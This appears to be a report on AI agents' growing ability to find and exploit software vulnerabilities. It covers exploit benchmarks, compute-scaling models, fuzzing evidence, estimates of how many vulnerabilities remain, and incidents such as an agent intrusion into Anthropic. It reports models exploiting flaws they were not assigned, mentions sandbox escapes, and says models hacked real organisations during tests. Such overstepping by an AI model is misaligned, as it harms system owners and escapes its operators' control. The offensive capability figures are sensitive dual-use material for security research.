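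By September, the models' skills at finding and exploiting bugs had diverged further. Anthropic repeated both tests with newer models, using a smaller set of about 830 entry points with known crashes. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found a memory error in about 80 percent of trials, but they gained complete control of 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. On the Firefox test, the same three models wrote 131, 221 and 245 full exploits in 250 attempts, which leaves almost no room for that test to measure further improvement.

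### Harder tests, with newer models

Two groups of academic researchers published harder tests in May 2026. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested AI agents on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with the engine's normal defences switched on. They gave each agent the patch that fixed the flaw and up to 300 turns, each a round of thinking and one action. The eight publicly available models almost always reached the faulty code and often crashed it, but then could not get out of V8's sandbox. Of these, only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one bug and with OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which suggests how much the work was worth when people did it.

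The agents in Lee and Brumley's main test could stop at any time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also count a version that told agents to continue if they stopped early. Across both versions, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the other test, which covers 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. With the main mitigations switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per success, counting the failures. Some failures were probably unavoidable, because not every flaw in the set can lead to control.

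Wang and colleagues counted only exploits that used the flaw they had supplied. Mythos Preview exploited a different flaw in another 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 did so in another 90, often after finding a more useful flaw in nearby code. Those exploits would be just as useful to an attacker. The researchers had special access with the usual safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

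Cheng and colleagues also tested smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test used 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. One or two rich contracts can account for a gap that size, so the dollar figures are only a rough guide to skill. The attacks did not require manipulating memory, so the models' progress extends beyond memory-safety errors.

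The newest models have made parts of these tests obsolete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, counting the best of five attempts at each bug. OpenAI thinks the model's memory of published vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published vulnerability and exploited that instead.

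To exclude such cases, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39 percent for Astra and 11.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory may not explain the whole fall from 100 to 39 percent, because the newer score appears to count how often attempts succeeded, while the older one took the best of five. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during this test Astra also found two zero-days it had not been given and used them in an exploit chain.

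On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 percent, against 17 percent for Mythos Preview in May. OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and used a slightly smaller set of tasks, so some of the increase may come from the looser conditions. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November with better results at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public gets the same model under the name Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse, and that organisations must apply for the Mythos version.

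### Defences that slow attackers and defences that stop them

Carlini and colleagues suspect that some mitigations work mainly by making exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". A person may give up after a week of fiddly work, but a company can run a hundred agents until one of them finishes. The researchers expect these mitigations to become considerably weaker, while hard barriers keep their value. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* makes the stronger claim that agents "render tedious mitigations useless".

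An AI agent can defeat a defence that hides an address by guessing repeatedly, but only if there are few enough possibilities. Suppose the defence chooses among 4,096 addresses and picks a new one after every wrong guess. At one guess a second, an attacker would need a little over an hour on average. With a trillion possibilities, the same attack would take more than 30,000 years.

For one of the ExploitBench flaws, from 2023, the only obstacle to a reliable exploit was the amount of tedious work it required. The existing public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with someone who had written one of them, but they quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach and got an exploit that worked almost every time.

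Wang and colleagues measured how well standard mitigations prevent exploits by repeating the successful ExploitGym tasks with the mitigations turned on. The table shows the number of exploits before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
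| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences stopped most exploits by every model, but the share that still worked rose from zero for the weakest models to 29 percent for the strongest. The table probably overstates the protection somewhat, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second try even with the defences still off. The researchers didn't repeat the tasks under those conditions to see how often that happens.

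The agents' methods also make it harder to separate tedious defences from hard ones. Carlini and colleagues call randomisation of the kernel's memory a hard barrier, along with the rule that memory can't hold both data and runnable code. Yet some ExploitGym agents got around memory randomisation in ordinary programs by altering only part of an address and guessing the rest, so whether randomisation is hard or merely tedious depends on the flaw an attacker starts with. In Heelan's hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 worked within the rule about data and code by building its exploit entirely from existing code.

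A hard barrier forces the attacker to find something else, usually another vulnerability, and cheaper searches make that easier. Suppose an attack needs three separate flaws and a search has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The chain then succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If better models raise each chance to 90 percent, the chain succeeds 73 percent of the time, although every barrier is as strong as before. Real flaws aren't independent, but the example shows why layers of defence can lose value quickly as flaws become easier to find.

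The best evidence that layered defences can hold is Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the Linux kernel remotely. The model found many flaws that someone could trigger over a network to write outside the permitted memory, but after several thousand scans it still hadn't turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. The same model had exploited the kernel from an ordinary account on the machine. Someone with an account can run programs there and has many ways to probe the kernel for a missing address, while an outsider can only send data and watch the replies. The failure dates from April, though, and is weak evidence of what later models could do with a larger budget.

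OpenAI's experts later set Astra a comparable task. They gave it the source code of an unnamed browser, up to 64 helper agents and no advice on how to proceed. After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and chained them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and took control of the system within 12 hours.

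An outside company, Irregular, got a less dramatic result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top "Elite" class. The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI's browser test allowed far more computing, or because the companies mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't yet tell, because OpenAI is withholding the names of its targets while their makers prepare patches.

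Both companies were testing the kind of software that has the most layers of defence. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, infers from ExploitBench that publicly available models can probably already take full control of less protected programs. ExploitBench didn't test such programs, but the ExploitGym results support the inference. GPT-5.4, which was publicly available in May, produced only 3 exploits against standard mitigations, compared with 54 without them.

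## What more computing power buys, and whether vulnerabilities run out

If Anthropic had spent $200,000 searching OpenBSD instead of $20,000, it probably wouldn't have found ten times as many bugs, because many of the extra runs would only have found the same bugs again. How quickly the returns fall matters for defence. If a program has few vulnerabilities, a defender who searches first can find nearly all of them. But if it has very many, an attacker with a bigger budget can always find some that the defender missed.

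### A model of repeated runs

Suppose a single run finds vulnerability i with probability pᵢ. Then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over every vulnerability in the program gives the average number of different ones that n runs find:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

An imaginary program has 40 vulnerabilities in four groups of ten. A run has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each vulnerability in the easiest group, and the chance falls by a factor of ten with each harder group. The table shows how many vulnerabilities the runs find on average.

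| Chance of finding each one in a single run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Total found, out of 40 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 36.3 |

Ten runs find about 8 vulnerabilities, 100 runs find about 17 and 1,000 runs find about 27. Each tenfold increase adds about ten because it finds nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities in one group and some in the next. At $20 a run, roughly the OpenBSD price, the first eight vulnerabilities cost about $26 each, the next ten about $180 each, and the ten after that about $1,800 each. An average such as OpenBSD's $500 per finding is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

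A better model has the same effect as a bigger budget. If a new model is ten times as likely to find each vulnerability in a single run, it finds as many vulnerabilities in 10 runs as the old model does in 100. At the same price per run, a search that used to cost $2,000 would cost $200.

The gain stays at ten because the example puts the same number of vulnerabilities in each difficulty group. If the hardest group were missing, the search would never find more than 30. If each harder group were twice as large as the one before, every tenfold increase in computing power would find more than the last. How many more vulnerabilities a search finds with extra computing power therefore depends on how many hard-to-find ones the program contains, which nobody knows in advance.

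### What fuzzing experiments found

The best evidence about real programs comes from fuzzing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

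One test used 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability. The researchers calculated that 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But in an eight-minute search, going from 1 machine to 32 added only about four vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to the number of extra vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97 percent of the variation.

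Böhme and Falk illustrate the second rule with Google, which was fuzzing software on 25,000 machines. Suppose these had stopped finding bugs, and a hundred times as many machines then found five critical ones in a month. Once Google had fixed those five, an attacker would need 250 million machines to have a chance of finding another five in a month.

The rule holds only if a program has a few easy bugs and many hard ones, with difficulties spread roughly as in the example of 40 vulnerabilities. If only one bug remained, doubling the machines would nearly double the chance of finding it. Böhme and Falk inferred the spread of difficulties from the shape of their curves and didn't measure it separately.

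The evidence is also thinner for vulnerabilities than for other measures, since most of the experiments counted how much code the fuzzers reached or how many programs crashed. The researchers simulated hundreds of machines by speeding up recordings of single-machine runs, as if all the machines shared every discovery instantly. Some programs departed from the straight line. In three of six larger programs, the number of useful new inputs grew even more slowly than the rule predicts. In another test, on the library libxml2, progress suddenly sped up, and a three-month run showed two straight-line phases, the second steeper than the first.

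Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported a result in *UniFuzz* that they thought might contradict the rule. Their system, later renamed UltraFuzz, divides the work of a standard fuzzer among many processor cores. They compared it on 12 programs with the same fuzzer running on one core for long enough to use the same total computing time. Dividing the work usually wastes some of that time, but with 4 units of computing, UniFuzz explored 1.09 times as many paths through the code as the single core did, and with 128 units, 1.28 times as many.

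This happens because the fuzzer doubles the number of changes it will try on an input when changing that input has just led to a new path. If two inputs could both lead to the same new path, a single core tries one first, and only that one gets the extra attempts. Several cores can try both at once, so both get them. On one program, UniFuzz doubled the attempts 1,501 times, compared with 544 for the single core.

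This contradicts Böhme and Falk's belief that their calculation was a best case, but the rule still mostly holds. As computing power rose 32-fold, from 4 to 128 units, UniFuzz's advantage grew by less than a fifth. The curve is a little steeper but still flattens. UniFuzz also triggered many more distinct crashes, but one bug can cause many different crashes.

### Whether agents that reason follow the same rule

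The probability model fits agents less well than fuzzers. Runs of the same AI model share its training and therefore its blind spots. If the AI model never recognises a certain kind of mistake, p is close to zero, and a thousand runs are little better than ten. Starting each run from a different file, as Anthropic does, reduces repetition but doesn't remove the blind spots.

Agents can also learn during a run. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* says a formula of this kind applies when the product and the fuzzer's settings stay the same and earlier discoveries barely affect the chance of later ones. An agent that understands a program better after an hour breaks the last condition. The formula may still be useful, since Microsoft found that a slightly altered version also describes fuzzers that learn from their results.

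There are theoretical reasons to expect falling returns even within one long run. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, include a simple model of an agent working through a task with many steps. At each step the agent has several options, so looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths it must explore. They assume that each extra step solves a fixed share of the tasks that were still unsolved. If p₀ is the success rate with an amount of compute C₀, the success rate with a larger amount C is

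p(C) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(C/C₀)⁻ᵏ

where k is larger when the extra steps solve more tasks and smaller when there are more options to explore. Suppose an agent solves 20 percent of tasks, and ten times the compute solves a fifth of the rest. Its success rate then rises to 36 percent with ten times the compute, 49 percent with a hundred times and 59 percent with a thousand times. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and the fixed share is an assumption, so the model needs checking against real agents.

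### Success rates at different budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on hacking tasks. In March 2026, its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Older models soon stopped improving as the budget grew, but models from November 2025 onwards kept improving. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

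This is the same logarithmic pattern as in fuzzing, and it makes hard tasks expensive compared with easy ones. Still, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker can double that spending many times before money becomes a serious obstacle.

A buyer also has to choose when to stop a run. The cost per success is high with a very small budget because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again because most agents still running have made a fatal mistake or met a problem they can't solve. AISI and its partner Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks.

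A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. The number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the human time, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

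Better models can make a larger token budget unnecessary. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. These tasks are therefore too easy to show what the two models could do with more tokens.

In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer measured how the dollars spent on each attempt affect success on Cybench, a set of 39 contest puzzles in which the agent must break into something to find a hidden text. They gave each attempt up to $2.10, then worked out which attempts would still have succeeded with a limit of $0.80. The higher limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, but it already solved over 91 percent of the puzzles under the lower limit. The agents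 didn't know their budgets, and might have worked differently if they had.

The same study gave agents the records of two simulated attacks and asked them to work out what had happened. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the key clue. Similarly, AISI says more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. On a set of healthcare tasks without such a check, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

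Even on a task whose results can be checked, extra computing power helps little if the model can't use those results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports how government AI bodies from several countries tested two openly available models, Models E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of puzzles. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely helped. Both models were already getting little from extra tokens before they reached 1 million.

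The transcripts show that Model E often spent tokens repeating itself. In 29 percent of its attempts, it ran exactly the same command at least three times in a row, and in 55 percent it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. More tokens let it continue in the same loop. In one case, it repeatedly stated that it had decided to give up.

Starting again was more useful. On InterCode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts, and Model F did so on 45. Both models could therefore solve these tasks, but not reliably, which is the situation the repeated-run model describes. An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97 percent of the time. For models like these, the same computing budget would solve more tasks in several short runs than in one long one.

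All these tests use tasks with known answers, and each task counts as solved only once. A search of a real program can keep finding different vulnerabilities, so the curves are only indirect evidence of how many new ones a larger budget would find. In August 2026, WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, described a more direct comparison. A team led by Yan Shoshitaishvili at Arizona State University found around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel using older GPT models. The count rose to around 600 when the team gave the models a workflow like the one used with Mythos, and to about 1,000 when it also trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

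In terms of the repeated-run model, the team raised p. But the article doesn't report how much computing each stage used, so some of the increase could have come from running more searches.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

About a decade ago, Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one is real progress if a program has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000, because an attacker would probably use a different one. The computer security researcher Dan Geer proposed estimating the number with methods biologists use to count animals. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, revive the idea for AI.

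In the first method, a biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62, of which 6 have marks. If the share of marked frogs in the pond is the same as in the second catch, the pond has 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. For software, two teams would search independently for vulnerabilities and compare their lists. A large overlap would suggest that few vulnerabilities remain.

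The second method removes what it catches. Suppose two equally thorough searches each find the same share of the vulnerabilities present, and developers fix the first batch before the second search begins. If the searches find n₁ and n₂, the original number was

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If a first search finds 80 vulnerabilities and a second search, after those are removed, finds 60, the estimated total is 320. If an AI system found 800 and then 720, the estimate would be 8,000, because removing the first 800 reduced the number found in the second search by only 10%.

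Aggarwal and Singh conclude that vulnerabilities are probably dense. They work at HackerOne, which earns money from vulnerability reports. The figures of 800 and 720 are invented. Their real evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla considered worth a CVE entry. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. This shows that years of expert review had missed many vulnerabilities, but not how many remain. Estimating that would take a second search of the same code with equal effort.

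Both methods also assume that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. In the imaginary program with 40 vulnerabilities, a first set of 100 runs finds 17.4 and a second set finds only 3.3 more. The formula estimates a total of 21, about half the true number, because it hardly counts the vulnerabilities that these runs almost never find. A drop in new discoveries may mean only that a particular method has reached its limits.

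For the Linux kernel, the estimated number of vulnerabilities depends heavily on how many were found by both searches. Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found 479, and the Arizona State team found about 1,000. The first method would put the total at about 1,200 if 400 were on both lists, but at about 9,600 if only 50 were. The WeLiveSecurity article doesn't give the overlap. Overlap also affects the value of defensive work, since a fix is useful only if someone else would have found the same flaw. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early paper on the question, points out that a study of bugs in the Linux and BSD kernels had neither separated vulnerabilities from other bugs nor calculated how often people rediscover them.

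### How quickly discoveries slow down

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, approach the question through the pace of discovery. Searchers find the easy vulnerabilities first, so the pace falls over time. Lohn and Jackson, who were at CSET, describe it with the formula

R = C × t^(−α)

Here R is the number of new vulnerabilities per week, t is the number of weeks since the search began, and C is the number expected in the first week. The exponent α measures how quickly the search becomes harder. A low α means the searcher keeps thinking of new places to look, which Lohn and Jackson call creativity.

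The values of α come from earlier studies. Simple fuzzers that change inputs blindly had an α between 2 and 4, while the people reporting bugs to a reward programme had an α of about 0.4 as a group. If α is above 1, the total number of vulnerabilities found approaches a fixed limit however long the search continues. If α is below 1, the total grows without approaching a limit until the program runs out of vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk's rule, that each tenfold increase in time adds the same number, applies when α is exactly 1.

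Lohn and Jackson compared a fuzzer and a human crowd with two imaginary AI systems. One is as creative as the crowd but ten times faster, and the other works at the crowd's pace with an α ten times smaller. The table applies the formula to these cases, starting at the end of the first week. In the table, "ten times faster" means that the system does ten weeks of the crowd's work every week.

| Searcher | C | α | Found in one year | Found in ten years |
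|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | about 43 | about 43 |
| Human crowd | 6 | 0.4 | about 100 | about 420 |
| AI, ten times faster | as the crowd | 0.4 | about 420 | about 1,700 |
| AI, more creative | 6 | 0.04 | about 270 | about 2,500 |

The fuzzer starts fastest but finds almost nothing new after a few months. The faster AI is ahead after a year, and the more creative one is ahead after ten years. An AI running ten times as fast finds only about four times as many vulnerabilities, so returns diminish, though less than in fuzzing.

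Lohn and Jackson suggest that more creative methods of searching for vulnerabilities could help attackers more than defenders. A developer who wants to remove vulnerabilities from a program before release benefits most from a fast search that soon stops finding new ones, because an attacker using the same method will find little afterwards. A more creative searcher keeps finding vulnerabilities for years, and each one needs a fix.

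The α of current AI agents is unknown. The crowd's α was low because its members had different knowledge and habits, and a thousand runs of one model may vary much less. If so, a single model would behave more like the fuzzer, with a burst of discoveries followed by a decline. Using several models or workflows should lower α, because each would search places the others don't.

### Will discoveries peak?

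The WeLiveSecurity article argues that vulnerability discoveries could peak. Over the past 30 years, people have written far more software than human researchers could ever check, but the amount is finite. AI might eventually check all of it, after which only better models would find anything new. Developers could also use the same models to check new software before release. The article acknowledges that this may be misplaced optimism.

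New code is one reason to doubt that discoveries would then fall close to zero. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that fuzzes open-source projects every day, usually for about ten minutes. Among 878 projects, the service found many bugs soon after a project joined, because those bugs predated the fuzzing. It kept finding bugs later, more often when the amount of code the fuzzers reached had risen or fallen. The researchers also cite a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs fuzzing found.

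Suppose, for example, that developers add ten vulnerabilities to a program each year, and testers find and fix half of those present. The number present settles at 20 before each year's search, and the testers find ten a year. If a new model lets them find 90 percent, they find 18 in the first year, 11 in the second and about ten each year after that. Discoveries peak, then fall back to the rate at which developers create new vulnerabilities. To lower that rate, developers would have to catch flaws before release or make fewer mistakes.

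A program that nobody changes gains no new vulnerabilities, so its supply could in principle run out, but a better model can start finding more. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the number of bugs is finite but "we're nowhere near the saturation point", because each new model exposes flaws that earlier tools couldn't find. It notes that years of fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has a reason to expect continued demand, but the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug and the Arizona State counts fit its argument, as does the imaginary program. After 1,000 runs of the old model have found 27 of that program's 40 vulnerabilities, further runs find few more. A model ten times as good would find another nine in its first 1,000 runs.

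It is unclear how many more models will bring such a jump. In the imaginary program, two tenfold improvements would leave almost nothing to find with the same budget. Real programs may have a much longer series of flaws that are harder and harder to find, and the evidence so far comes from a period when models were improving quickly. If discoveries declined while models kept improving, that would be much stronger evidence that flaws are running out than a decline with a single model would be.

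Defenders can benefit from searching without finding every vulnerability. According to Microsoft's analysis of fuzzing, a company will stop when further searching is no longer worth the money, but states and other attackers who aren't seeking a profit can continue. The analysis still recommends fuzzing, mainly because it raises the cost for new attackers. In the imaginary program, an attacker who starts before the defender needs only one or two runs, costing about $30, to find a vulnerability. If the defender has already made 1,000 runs and fixed the vulnerabilities found, an attacker with the same model needs about 250 runs on average, costing $5,000. The higher cost would discourage a casual criminal but not an intelligence agency, and only users who had installed the fixes would be protected.

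## Where human expertise is still needed

Computing power can replace an expert only on tasks that a machine can attempt many times and check for itself. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives two conditions for this. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough ability to learn from each attempt. It also needs a fast, accurate way to check its solutions without human involvement.

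Exploit development meets both conditions, as the QuickJS experiment showed. Heelan adds a third property that may matter: the agent can finish searching offline before using its solution on the victim. He is less confident that more tokens will bring results when some of the search has to happen on the victim's systems.

### Flaws that look like normal use

A business-logic flaw lets someone break an application's own rules through what looks like ordinary use. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Graylog, a program companies use to store and search activity logs. Graylog's users can create access keys, which other software uses like passwords to connect to Graylog. Ordinary users are supposed to create keys only for their own accounts, but Graylog checked only whether they had permission to create keys, not whose account the key was for. A user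 who learned an administrator's public ID could therefore request a key for the administrator's account and gain the administrator's powers.

When one user creates a key for another, nothing crashes, and the server sends the same successful reply as it does to a legitimate request. To detect the flaw, an agent needs the information that users aren't supposed to do this.

Yang and colleagues built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 such flaws from software in nine programming languages. They needed a separate verifier for each flaw, whereas AddressSanitizer checks for memory errors in the same way in every program. The verifier for Graylog, for example, compared the person who requested a key with the owner of the key that came back. The researchers worked out each verifier's rule from the published warning and the patch, had people review it, and confirmed that the verifier reacted to the vulnerable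 version but not the repaired one. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no warning or patch to work from.

The researchers also removed product names and other identifying details, because a name such as Graylog might let a model reproduce the published flaw from its training data. Six agents each tried to find every flaw once with the source code and once without it, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23 percent of its attempts. Across all six agents, access to the source code raised the success rate from 11 to 18 percent. Together, the agents found 63 of the flaws and missed the other 69.

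To see whether a bigger budget would help, Yang and colleagues took ten of the flaws that all six agents had missed. They allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Only eight of the 160 attempts succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. The AI companies' safeguards blocked another 21 attempts, including all 20 of Astra's, so the experiment couldn't measure what the newest model can do.

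Five of the eight successes finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so the larger budget can explain at most three. GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't taken part in the first round, produced four of the eight. The other four came from models that had missed the same flaws before, and some of those models may just have been luckier the second time.

Agents often spent the extra money on the wrong idea. On Grav, a program for managing websites, GPT-5.6 Sol used its full hour and $27.62 testing theories about password resets and two-factor login that were unrelated to the flaw. The most common reason for failure in the main test, at 35 percent, was that the agent did not identify which users should be barred from which actions. On Gitea, a program for sharing code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but did not identify that a collaborator with read-only access shouldn't see an unpublished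 release. It got no credit for the four defects, so AnonVul's scores may understate the agents' practical usefulness.

Hiding the names also made the test harder than a real search. When the researchers restored them for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 percent. Some of that increase came from the model recalling published flaws, which wouldn't help anyone find a new one. But real attackers know which product they are attacking, and a model's general knowledge of how that product works helps them. The success rate for unknown flaws in well-known products is probably somewhere between 21 and 41 percent.

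Anthropic reports better results with Mythos Preview, which Carlini and colleagues say found a large number of logic flaws in web applications, including some that let strangers make themselves administrators or log in without a password or two-factor code. It also found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. The researchers say the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. However, they don't give a count or a rate of false reports, and they acknowledge that they had a near-perfect verifier for memory errors but not for logic flaws.

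Many of Anthropic's examples are vulnerabilities that break rules nearly all software shares. A model doesn't need special knowledge of a website to understand that its login page should keep strangers out. The rules in the Graylog and Gitea cases are specific to those products, and an agent has to infer them. This may explain much of the difference between Anthropic's results and AnonVul's, although Mythos Preview may also be better than the models Yang and colleagues tested.

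The lack of a verifier is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. The security writer Adam Shostack argues in *Vulnerability Finding* that attackers care less about false reports because their work includes building a working exploit, which weeds them out. An attacker who has gained the administrator privileges they wanted doesn't need to know which rule the program broke, but a developer who receives a report has to decide whether it describes a flaw or intended behavior.

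### One mistake inside a live network

An agent that develops an exploit on its own copy of a program can crash that copy a thousand times. But people and software monitor a company's live network, and one suspicious login may be enough for them to shut the intruder out and close the hole. Heelan says attackers must work partly in the live network to break in, move from machine to machine, keep their access and copy data out.

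Extra attempts can hurt an attacker in a live network, because each action may alert the defenders. If each action has a 1 percent chance of doing so, an agent that takes 50 actions goes unnoticed 61 percent of the time, but one that takes 300 goes unnoticed only 5 percent of the time. Attackers can reduce the risk by practising on copies of the victim's software, but they rarely know enough to copy the whole network. A better model would help mainly by taking fewer or safer actions.

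Heelan suggests gauging AI's progress at an intruder's work by watching a lawful job, site reliability engineering. These engineers keep companies' live systems running, and they face a constraint similar to an intruder's, since one wrong command can delete the main database. As of January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies start selling agents that do it using general-purpose models, he thinks the same models will probably be able to do much of an intruder's work too.

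Attackers are already using AI. Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations in 2025 (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests.

The most detailed recent case is an intrusion into Anthropic by Cathedral, a security startup. Cathedral was founded by four former engineers from the US Department of Government Efficiency, according to Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026). In October 2026, it said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It ran the test under a programme that lets outside researchers look for and report vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. The agents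 got in through flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

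According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. The Post also asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

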